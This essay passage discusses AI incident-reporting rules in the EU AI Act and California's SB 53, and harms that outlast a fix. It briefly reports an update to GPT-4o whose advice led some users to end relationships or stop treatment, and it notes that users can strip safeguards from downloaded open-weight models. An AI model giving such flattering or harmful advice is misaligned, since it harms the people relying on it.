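The deadlines for monitoring high-risk systems and reporting serious incidents may not have moved with the others. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* says that these duties have applied to AI in some regulated products since 2 August 2026. If that reading is right, some manufacturers must already monitor for failures, two years before they must meet the Act's design requirements. The same law gave the AI Office power to evaluate general-purpose models, require companies to fix problems, and fine them.

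California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, also covers developers of the most advanced models. The law took effect in January 2026 and requires them to report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Both sets of rules depend mainly on someone recognising a serious incident, so they are better suited to a cyberattack than to a model that gives millions of people slightly worse advice. Harm from slightly worse advice may never produce an event that a company has to report.

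### Harm that remains after a fix

Someone who relapses after using nicotine patches can try to quit again, and many smokers need several attempts. Some AI failures are also easy to recover from. If a user notices that a model's answer is wrong, the error does little harm and the developer can correct the fault.

A rollback can't undo what people did on the model's advice. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within about five days of starting to release an update, but anyone who had ended a relationship or stopped a treatment because of the update still faced the consequences. If a model helps someone build a weapon, the developer may learn of it only after an attack, and a rollback won't remove the knowledge that person gained.

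Developers can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights, the numbers that make it work. They can publish a safer version, but anyone who prefers the old one can keep it, remove its safeguards and run it where the developer can't see the conversations. Developers therefore have to test such a model for dangerous abilities before release and allow for what skilled users may later add to it.
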